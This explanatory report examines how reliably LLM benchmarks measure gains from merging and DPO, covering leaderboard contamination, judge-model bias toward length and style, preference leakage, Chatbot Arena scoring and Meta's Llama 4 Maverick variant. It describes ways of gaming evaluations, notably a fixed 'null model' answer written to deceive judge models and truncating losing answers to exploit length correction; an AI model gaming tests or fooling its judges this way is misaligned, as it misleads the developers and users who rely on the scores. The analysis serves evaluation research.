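| Test | Mistral-7B | Cybertron v2 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Marcoro14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 59.98 | 68.26 | 67.75 | 69.80 |
| HellaSwag | 83.31 | 85.85 | 86.23 | 87.13 |
| MMLU | 64.16 | 63.23 | 65.24 | 65.11 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.15 | 64.63 | 55.94 | 63.54 |
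| Winogrande | 78.37 | 80.98 | 81.45 | 81.61 |
| GSM8K | 37.83 | 55.04 | 71.49 | 70.89 |
| Average | 60.97 | 69.67 | 71.35 | 73.01 |

Q-bert's two merges raised the average by 1.7 points, but only because GSM8K rose by 16 points after a maths model was added. The average of the other five tests fell by 1.3 points. The overall average rose by another 1.7 points between Q-bert's merge and Marcoro14, with three-quarters of that gain coming from TruthfulQA. The total rise from Cybertron v2 to Marcoro14 was 3.3 points, mostly from improvement on the one kind of maths problem that GSM8K tests.

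TruthfulQA scores also fell by almost nine points over Q-bert's merges. This counts against Phil337's theory that the boosts from contamination in each parent add up, since Cybertron lost some of its advantage when its weights were mixed with others.

Selection alone can raise scores in this way, without any contamination. Suppose 100 merges are equally good, and their averages differ only because some suit the test questions slightly better, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the 100 can be expected to score about one point above the group's average. That advantage would disappear on new questions. But the leaderboard used the same questions every time, so a merge of two lucky models could keep some of the advantage of each, and the next round of selection could add more. One point was a large gap at the top of the ranking, where Cybertron v2 had overtaken v1 by about 0.2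 points.

Selection also spreads contamination, because a model trained on test questions scores higher and other people are then more likely to choose it as a parent. One participant in rishiraj's discussion compared the ranking to a machine-learning competition on Kaggle "with a leaked test set".

### Why Hugging Face hid merges

Hugging Face responded by leaving merges out of the leaderboard's default view, though users could still see them by unticking a box. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this put merges in the same category as flagged and deleted models. gate369 had reached first place several times with models that most visitors never saw.

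Staff replied that it was "almost impossible to get a clear view of the model lineage". With an ordinary fine-tune, people know the base model and can ask about the fine-tuning data. But the leaderboard now had merges of merges of deleted models, which were easy to contaminate by accident. Staff had also noticed that after a few rounds of merging, fine-tuning and DPO, high scores often did not carry over to actual use. In the MistralTrix discussion, clefourrier gave a simpler reason, that most visitors weren't interested in merges.

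Phil337 supported the decision with the example of Einstein v4, a fine-tune of Mistral-7B that averaged 66.7 but performed about as well in private tests as merges that averaged around 76.

To hide merges, the leaderboard relied on developers to label them honestly. It required a model card and a licence, but staff said they had no good way to make people declare parent models or training data. They also had to investigate every reported model by hand.

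### The case for merges

Some people who distrusted the scores still liked the models. Trinity-v1 was Phil337's first choice, and in the *Discussion thread* on contamination Phil337 wrote that merges had "fewer blind spots" than their parents. For example, Phil337 put the true average of CatPPT, a merge with some further fine-tuning, at about 67 and its parents' at about 65, while the leaderboard gave it 72.3. If those estimates are right, the merge was a real improvement, but a much smaller one than its rank suggested. Labonne also thought the current merges seemed to perform better than uncontaminated models.

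fblgit argued that seeing some GSM8K problems could not raise a model's ARC score by two points, so the merges must have gained some general ability. The argument is weaker than it looks, because training Turdus on Winogrande questions had raised its ARC score by almost exactly that much.

Large developers use merging too. Yadav and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as examples, and say that developers commonly average versions of a model from different training stages, datasets or settings to make it more robust. A company doing this knows where every version came from and can test the result on questions nobody outside has seen. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys uses from domain specialisation to safety alignment. Merging is a sound technique, and the doubts about the leaderboard's merges concern how people chose the parent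 models and measured the results.

### Controlled studies of merging

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They trained specialist models in eight kinds of task, such as summarisation, then merged two, four, six or eight of them by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE-TIES. Half of these specialist models started from the pretrained model and half from an instruction-tuned version.

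Merging worked much better when the specialists were built from an instruction-tuned model than from one that was only pretrained. At 8 billion parameters, merges of two specialists built from a pretrained model reached 66% of the specialists' own performance, and merges of eight reached only 39%. With instruction-tuned models, the figures were 91% and 86%. Merges usually beat the model they started from on kinds of task that no specialist had trained on. Merges of more than six large instruction-tuned specialists also beat a single model trained on all the tasks. At 64 billion parameters, the four merging methods did about equally well, so plain averaging was enough.

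*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that larger models are easier to merge and that most of the benefit comes from the first few models merged.

These specialist models had clearly separate tasks, unlike the overlapping chat models that people merged for the leaderboard. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested merges much closer to the leaderboard's in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. For each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they downloaded 12 public fine-tunes from the Hugging Face Hub. They merged random groups of these fine-tunes using six methods and ran 16 tests on the merged models with the leaderboard's testing program. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the original model, in points.

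| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, gave reliable gains. Model Stock stays close to the original model when the fine-tunes changed its weights in different directions. The last three methods split the weight changes into separate directions and reweight them, which seems to work poorly when the changes from different fine-tunes are unrelated.

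A single fine-tune scored 1.11 points below the original model on average, so most of the gain from merging made up for that loss, and only a little was improvement over the original. Task arithmetic with all 12 fine-tunes also beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four original models, but never for Llama 3.1 8B.

Goddard and colleagues had already seen simple merging methods do best on a smaller scale. They merged Llama-2-7B-Chat with Meditron-7B, a medical model built on the same base. Averaging and SLERP each beat both parents on all six medical and general tests, and scored within half a point of each other on every test. TIES did worse on almost every test, and DARE-TIES did worse on all of them. On MMLU, averaging scored 48.4, TIES 45.0 and DARE-TIES 41.2.

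Hitit and colleagues merged randomly chosen fine-tunes, and even their best method gained only about one point on average across the four original models. The largest average gain was 1.8 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, and merges of two fine-tunes gained almost nothing. People on the leaderboard chose which models to merge deliberately, so they may have done better than random selection would. The study's 16 tests also did not include GSM8K, the source of most of the lineage's gain. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that merging alone produced several points of general improvement.

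### DPO's share of a merge's score

Marcoro14's ancestors had been trained with SFT, several rounds of DPO on different datasets, Starling's reinforcement learning and an unpublished technique, so its rank is no better evidence for DPO than for any of the other methods. When a merged model's lineage is unknown, as it was for many merges, a high rank shows only that some combination of training, mixing and selection did well on six public tests.

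The effect of the last DPO step can sometimes be measured. When Argilla applied DPO to Marcoro14, using pairs with GSM8K training problems removed, AGIEval rose from 44.66 to 45.4 and GPT4All from 76.24 to 76.47, according to the *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B slerp* listing. When Argilla applied DPO to Beagle14 with a mix of two datasets, the average over four test suites rose from 59.40 to 60.66, and TruthfulQA again gained the most, at 2.2 points. These gains are small and believable, but both models had DPO-trained ancestors. The effect of another round of DPO on such models may differ considerably from its effect on a model that has only been through SFT.

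## Chat scores given by a judge model

Zephyr and Tülu 2 gained far more from DPO on chat benchmarks scored by a judge model than on fixed tests. Leaked test questions and merging explain little of the chat gains, so the value of those gains depends on what the judge rewards and how closely its choices match people's.

### From verdicts to scores

MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after writing a travel blog post, the model must rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4 judges each answer on its own, writing a short explanation and then giving a grade from 1 to 10. The final score is the mean of the 160 grades.

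The grading prompt lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors for GPT-4 to consider. Long answers have an advantage on at least two of these. The prompt does not mention refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their paper "largely neglects safety".

AlpacaEval uses comparisons instead of grades. The tested model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and the judge sees each pair of answers in random order. *RainbowPO*, a 2024 paper on combining DPO variants, notes that the makers of AlpacaEval (*RainbowPO*, 2024) checked the judge against 20,000 human annotations. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The judge gives a probability $f$ that the model's answer $z_m$ to instruction $x$ is better than the baseline's answer $z_b$, and the win rate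 is the average:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x).$$

The original AlpacaEval compared models with text-davinci-003, a much weaker baseline than AlpacaEval 2's, and Zephyr beat it about 90% of the time. A model that scores 20% on AlpacaEval 2 can therefore be better than one that scores 80% on the original.

Arena-Hard has harder questions. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They grouped the prompts by topic and had GPT-4 Turbo check each one for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. They drew 500 prompts, mostly technical, from the best groups. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, generates its own solution first, then compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point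 scale. It does this twice per prompt, once with the answers in each order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

Li and colleagues compared the three benchmarks on 20 well-known models. In the table, "pairs separated" is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
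|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Pairs separated | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |

MT-Bench ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did, but it separated fewer than a quarter of the pairs with confidence. Vicuna-33B scored higher than Llama-2-70B-Chat on MT-Bench (7.12 to 6.86) but lower on Arena-Hard (8.6% to 11.6%), where their confidence intervals don't overlap. Zephyr's MT-Bench gains of 0.36 and 0.70 from DPO deserve similar caution.

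### Agreement with people

To find out whether GPT-4 could stand in for human raters, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two human raters agreed 81% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and guessing would give 33%.

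These figures are good, but they depend heavily on which models the judge is comparing. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model that often fails to answer at all. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed only about 70% of the time when two models had similar win rates. Agreement rose to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Two versions of DPO usually produce models with similar win rates, where agreement is at the low end of that range.

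Rank correlations have the same weakness. Ranking 38 models of very different ability correctly is easier than ranking 20 strong ones, which may be why length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98 in its makers' test and 0.92 in Li and colleagues' test. Neither correlation measures how often the benchmark picks the better of two models trained from the same starting point.

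The judge is also inconsistent when answers are close. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked GPT-4 to choose between the two answers. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and in most other cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Showing the answers in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, largely fixes this, but the effect of long answers is harder to correct for.

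### Length and the correction for it

People also tend to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information. AlpacaEval at first did not adjust its scores for length, because the human raters in its data had a similar preference. Then developers began to compete on the leaderboard, and some models gave longer answers than people would prefer.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much a model's score could rise without any training. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when a line added to the prompt asked for a concise answer, and 64.3% when the line asked for as much detail as possible.

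Their solution was to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

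Here $q(y=1)$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. The gap $\theta_m - \theta_b$ measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, while the $\psi$ terms let models differ in how much that difficulty matters. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets the effect of length. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so a difference in length matters less and less as it grows. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues drop the length term and average over the instructions:

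$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0 and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 0.6. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, and the model's predicted chance of winning is 49%. Without the length term, it is 38%.

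A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting short every answer that was going to lose, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The shortened answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still above the raw rate.

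With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The ranking also changed, as these four models show.

| Model | Answer length relative to baseline | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Rank |
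|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's Mistral DPO model, best of 16 answers | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | 2 → 10 |
| Contextual's Mistral KTO model | 123% | 33.2% | 29.7% | 3 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | 7 → 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 29 → 9 |

Before the correction for length, two open models built on Mistral ranked above Claude 3 Opus and every version of GPT-4 except GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues observed that open models with preference tuning fell furthest in rank, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer answers. But the two Mistral models lost only four or five points each, and fell eight places mainly because models with shorter answers gained more than ten points.

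### How much of DPO's gain was length?

A later paper makes it possible to estimate how much of DPO's gain comes from length. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two base models with SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback, much as Hugging Face had trained Zephyr. They measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without length control. The last column below, derived from their scores, shows the factor by which DPO multiplied the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing).

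| Base model | Win rate | SFT | After DPO | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Raw | 3.7% | 17.7% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Length-controlled | 6.8% | 19.2% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Raw | 4.8% | 13.1% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Length-controlled | 8.5% | 17.2% | 2.2 |

The logarithm of the odds is a fairer scale than percentage points for measuring how much length contributes to the gain, because the regression adds up effects on that scale. Moving from 4% to 8% takes as large a change in the regression as moving from about 31% to 48%. Length control seems to make little difference to the gain in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale length accounts for 31% of DPO's gain with Llama and 27% with Qwen. This is a rough calculation from two training runs, but it suggests that most of DPO's gain came from something other than length.

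Tülu 2's gains of about 10 points on AlpacaEval were measured before the benchmark corrected for length, and DPO had also made its answers longer. On a later version of AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo gained 14 points just from being asked for detail, so length could explain a good part of Tülu 2's gains too.

### Style and family resemblance

Judges respond to formatting and tone as well as length, which is the easiest of the three to measure. When Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B not to use markdown, the symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists, its Arena-Hard score fell from 44.5% to 37.5%. They then corrected the scores for this formatting as well as length, which shrank the gap to under two points. They advertise a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human rankings, but that figure applies only after a similar correction to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

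No such correction can cover everything people mean by style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argues more broadly that judge models in alignment benchmarks give more weight to an answer's style than to its content.

An experiment in the MT-Bench paper shows that a model can learn a high-scoring style from little data. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. With only 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, almost the same as the 6.00 it reached with about 77 times as much text. Its MMLU score was 37.3 with the small set and 47.1 with the large one. From the small set it had learned, in their words, "a style preferred by GPT-4", but much less knowledge. The training method was SFT, so the problem is not limited to DPO. Part of the gain is real, though, since a base model that learns to answer the question has become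 more useful.

Judge models may also favour their own answers or those of their developer's other models. In the same paper, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, but there were too few models to rule out chance. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models 0.6 places higher on average than people did, and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower.

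For DPO, the more important case is a judge related to the source of the training data. Researchers have used the term "preference leakage" since 2025 for cases where a model is trained on another model's answers or ratings, and that same model or a close relative then grades it. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Starling were all trained on GPT-4's preferences before GPT-4 judged them. Judges seem to favour their own company's models only slightly, by less than one place in the ranking. But DPO trains directly on the rater's choices, so it could make a model resemble its judge more than sharing a developer does. A fair test would train two copies of a model, each on ratings from a different company's judge, then have both judges score both copies.

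### A fixed answer that beat the best models

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether somebody could cheat these benchmarks. The team submitted a "null model" that replied to every question with the same text, which answered none of them. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) was the judge on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Best verified model at the time |
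|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, opening questions | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The team wrote the text to deceive the judge, without using the benchmarks' own questions. Simpler fixed answers containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The experiment is therefore no evidence that DPO models had found the same trick by accident, and anyone who read the answers would have noticed it at once. It does show that a judge's score means little unless somebody also reads the answers. Length control did not help, because the fixed answer was short and the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

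### Preference-tuned models that scored below SFT

By 2026 OpenAI had retired gpt-4-1106-preview, so nobody could repeat the original Arena-Hard evaluations. Qu and colleagues wanted to know how older models would score with a current judge, so they took nine models from the 2024 study that introduced SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. One was an SFT model based on Llama-3-8B, and the other eight had each gone through a different kind of preference tuning.

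GPT-4.1 was the judge for both the original Arena-Hard, which used GPT-4-0314 as the baseline, and the harder Arena-Hard v2.0, which used OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The table also gives AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for the same methods.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.8% | 6.3 | 26.4% | 9.2% |
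| CPO | 11.2% | 6.4 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 19.7% | 6.9 | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 19.2% | 6.6 | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 19.5% | 6.8 | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 8.6% | 6.6 | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 6.4% | 5.5 | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 16.9% | 6.8 | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.1% | 5.9 | 7.7% | 0.5% |

All eight preference-tuned models scored below the SFT model on both versions of Arena-Hard, and none of their 95% confidence intervals overlapped with the SFT model's. Seven of the eight beat the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2, and six did on MT-Bench. The DPO model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was nearly triple the SFT model's, but its score on another benchmark was more than a third lower.

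The columns don't all describe the same models. Qu and colleagues trained their own models for AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, following the SimPO study's recipe, but used the study's published models for Arena-Hard. They report that the two sets of models had very similar results on six fixed tests, so this difference probably doesn't explain the reversal. They offer no explanation for the reversal and conclude only that the new judge's scores may not be comparable with the old ones.

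One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 penalizes some habit that these models learned in preference tuning because GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo rated it highly. Changing the judge can alter Arena-Hard's ranking. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena fell from 93.2% to 77.0%, and with Llama-3-70B it fell to 70.5%. Preference leakage would also fit, since the models had trained on GPT-4's ratings and were then scored by a less closely related judge. But losing that unfair advantage should only bring a model back towards its SFT score, so a score well below that would require the new judge to penalize habits the old one rewarded.

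The questions may matter more than the judge. AlpacaEval consists of fairly simple instructions, while Arena-Hard consists of requests for code, proofs and technical solutions. Preference tuning could improve answers to everyday questions and worsen answers to difficult ones. The fixed tests give little support to this idea. In the models that Qu and colleagues trained, DPO raised the GSM8K score from 49.2 to 55.0 and left MMLU almost unchanged. But those tests require only short answers, so they would not show whether a model had become worse at writing a long program.

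A technical fault is also possible. For instance, if the testing program cut off answers at a certain length, it would lower the scores of the models with the longest answers most. Qu and colleagues give no answer lengths for this experiment, so readers cannot check. The results point in the same direction on two sets of questions, which makes a fault in either set less likely, but both runs could share a fault in how the models generated their answers.

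The SFT model's score is suspiciously high. With the original judge, Meta's finished chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6% on Arena-Hard, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 18.9% and 24.8% depending on the version. The SFT model had one round of SFT on UltraChat and wins under 4% of raw comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so it would be surprising if it were better than all of them. Either GPT-4.1 gives this kind of model much higher scores than the original judge did, or something went wrong. Any explanation has to cover the high SFT score as well as the low scores after preference tuning.

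The retired GPT-4 version was also AlpacaEval 2's standard judge, and Qu and colleagues don't name the judge behind their AlpacaEval 2 results. If they used GPT-4.1 there too, the change of judge cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO still did well on AlpacaEval 2. Grading one stored set of answers with several judges would resolve much of the uncertainty, as would having people compare a few hundred Arena-Hard answers from the SFT and DPO models.

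Until someone does that, the experiment is poor evidence that preference tuning makes models worse. It is much better evidence that a large gain on one judged benchmark may not carry over to another, even when both correlate closely with human votes.

### Comparisons that a judge can support

The practical case for judge models is strong. An evaluation costs $10 to $20 and runs quickly, while a new model may take weeks or months to get enough votes on Chatbot Arena. Without judges, small groups would have had to choose training settings using multiple-choice tests whose scores barely change with preference tuning. GPT-4 also agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, so a single paid rater would not have been much more reliable.

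Newer judges still have these problems. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared judge models on answers that people had labelled, and the stronger ones agreed with the labels about 65% to 77% of the time. Their own judge was at the top of that range, and they had trained it with DPO to make it less sensitive to the order, length and format of answers. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt scored between 50.65 and 75.00 depending on the category, where guessing would score about 50.

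Judged scores are most trustworthy when they show a large difference between two models that share a starting point, and when both models are scored with the same judge version, questions and baseline, and with a correction for length. The DPO gains on AlpacaEval 2 in Qu and colleagues' own models meet most of these conditions. They support the claim that a GPT-4-type judge rates DPO above SFT on ordinary requests. A second judge from another company would strengthen such a result. When Li and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 96.5%, higher than with either judge alone.

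Small differences between preference-tuning methods are much less reliable. SimPO, R-DPO and DPO scored 19.7%, 19.5% and 19.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, but each score has a standard error of about one point, so the benchmark cannot rank the three. Scores from different years are also unsafe to compare if the judge or baseline has changed, and developers may be unable to repeat an old evaluation because its judge no longer exists.

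A judged score is also more useful when paired with tests of other abilities. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) plots AlpacaEval 2 win rates against average accuracy on ten fixed tests after each of five epochs of training. The plot shows whether a model loses general ability as its win rate rises.

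## Rankings from user votes on Chatbot Arena

Judge models replace human readers, and the makers of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard checked their results against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Votes avoid two problems with the earlier evidence. Users ask their own questions, so there is no fixed test to leak, and no judge model that might favour answers like its own. But the ranking still depends on what users ask, which version of a model its developer submits and how many others they tried first.

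### From a vote to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how the site collects votes. A user types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The user then votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

A simple share of battles won would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. For each battle $i$, let $X_i$ be a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the left-hand model wins and 0 if it loses. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the fit as

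$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta),\, Y_i\big).$$

The term $X_i^\top\beta$ is the difference in strength between the two models, and $\sigma$ converts it into the predicted probability that the left-hand model wins. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual result. The fit therefore finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

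To get the published Arena scores, the site multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds a constant. The expected win rate of model A over model B, leaving ties aside, is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}.$$

| Gap in Arena score | Expected win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |

### How close the top models are

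The gaps at the top are now very small. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives these scores for the week ending 6 September 2026, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
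| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

Only 15 points separated first place from tenth, so users would be expected to prefer the top model to the tenth in about 52 of every 100 votes that pick a winner. Most people could not notice that difference in their own use.

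Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank to show this uncertainty. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Claude Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512. No model's interval lay entirely above that, and five others in the table reached above 1502, so its spread was first to sixth. Claude Fable 5.1 had far fewer votes, and its spread ran from first to outside the top ten.

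Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Muse Spark 1.1 could have ranked as high as fourth, so by this rule the first and tenth models were tied, even though their confidence intervals did not overlap.

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, not the possibility that Arena's users ask unusual questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many users are developers and that the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters. It also mentions a released sample of 33,000 conversations that had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. More votes from the same people would narrow the intervals without making the questions more representative.

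### Correcting votes for style

People reward length and formatting, as judge models do. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with what people said about them. They added four style features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The new fit is

$$\hat\beta, \hat\gamma = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta + Z_i^\top\gamma),\, Y_i\big).$$

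Here $Z_i$ holds the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference affects votes. As in length-controlled AlpacaEval, the extra term removes the effect of style from the models' strengths.

The length measure is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so a 20-token difference counts for much more when the answers are short. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the measure is 20/1,020, or 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33.

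Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

The correction can also remove too much. When a model works through a reasoning problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is more likely to be right. The regression cannot separate votes for the extra length from votes for the better reasoning. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and propose randomized trials to resolve it. The four features also miss some kinds of style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, after the site's team noticed that newer models were more expressive.

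If a DPO model's answers have become longer, as Tülu 2's did, the uncorrected score may overstate its quality and the length-corrected score may understate it. Doing well on both scores is stronger evidence of quality than doing well on only one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights. In the announcement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta's head of generative AI advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version in second place, above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

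Testers noticed that the experimental version on Arena behaved differently from the one Meta had released for download. According to *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*, Meta had specially tuned the Arena version for chat. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was one of many variants Meta experiments with.

On 8 April the site's team said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to optimize for human preference. They added that Meta had not interpreted the rules as they expected developers to. They published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by 12 April, though the score differences between models were often marginal. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* puts the downloadable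 version 15th of 101 at the time of its launch on an index that combines many tests.

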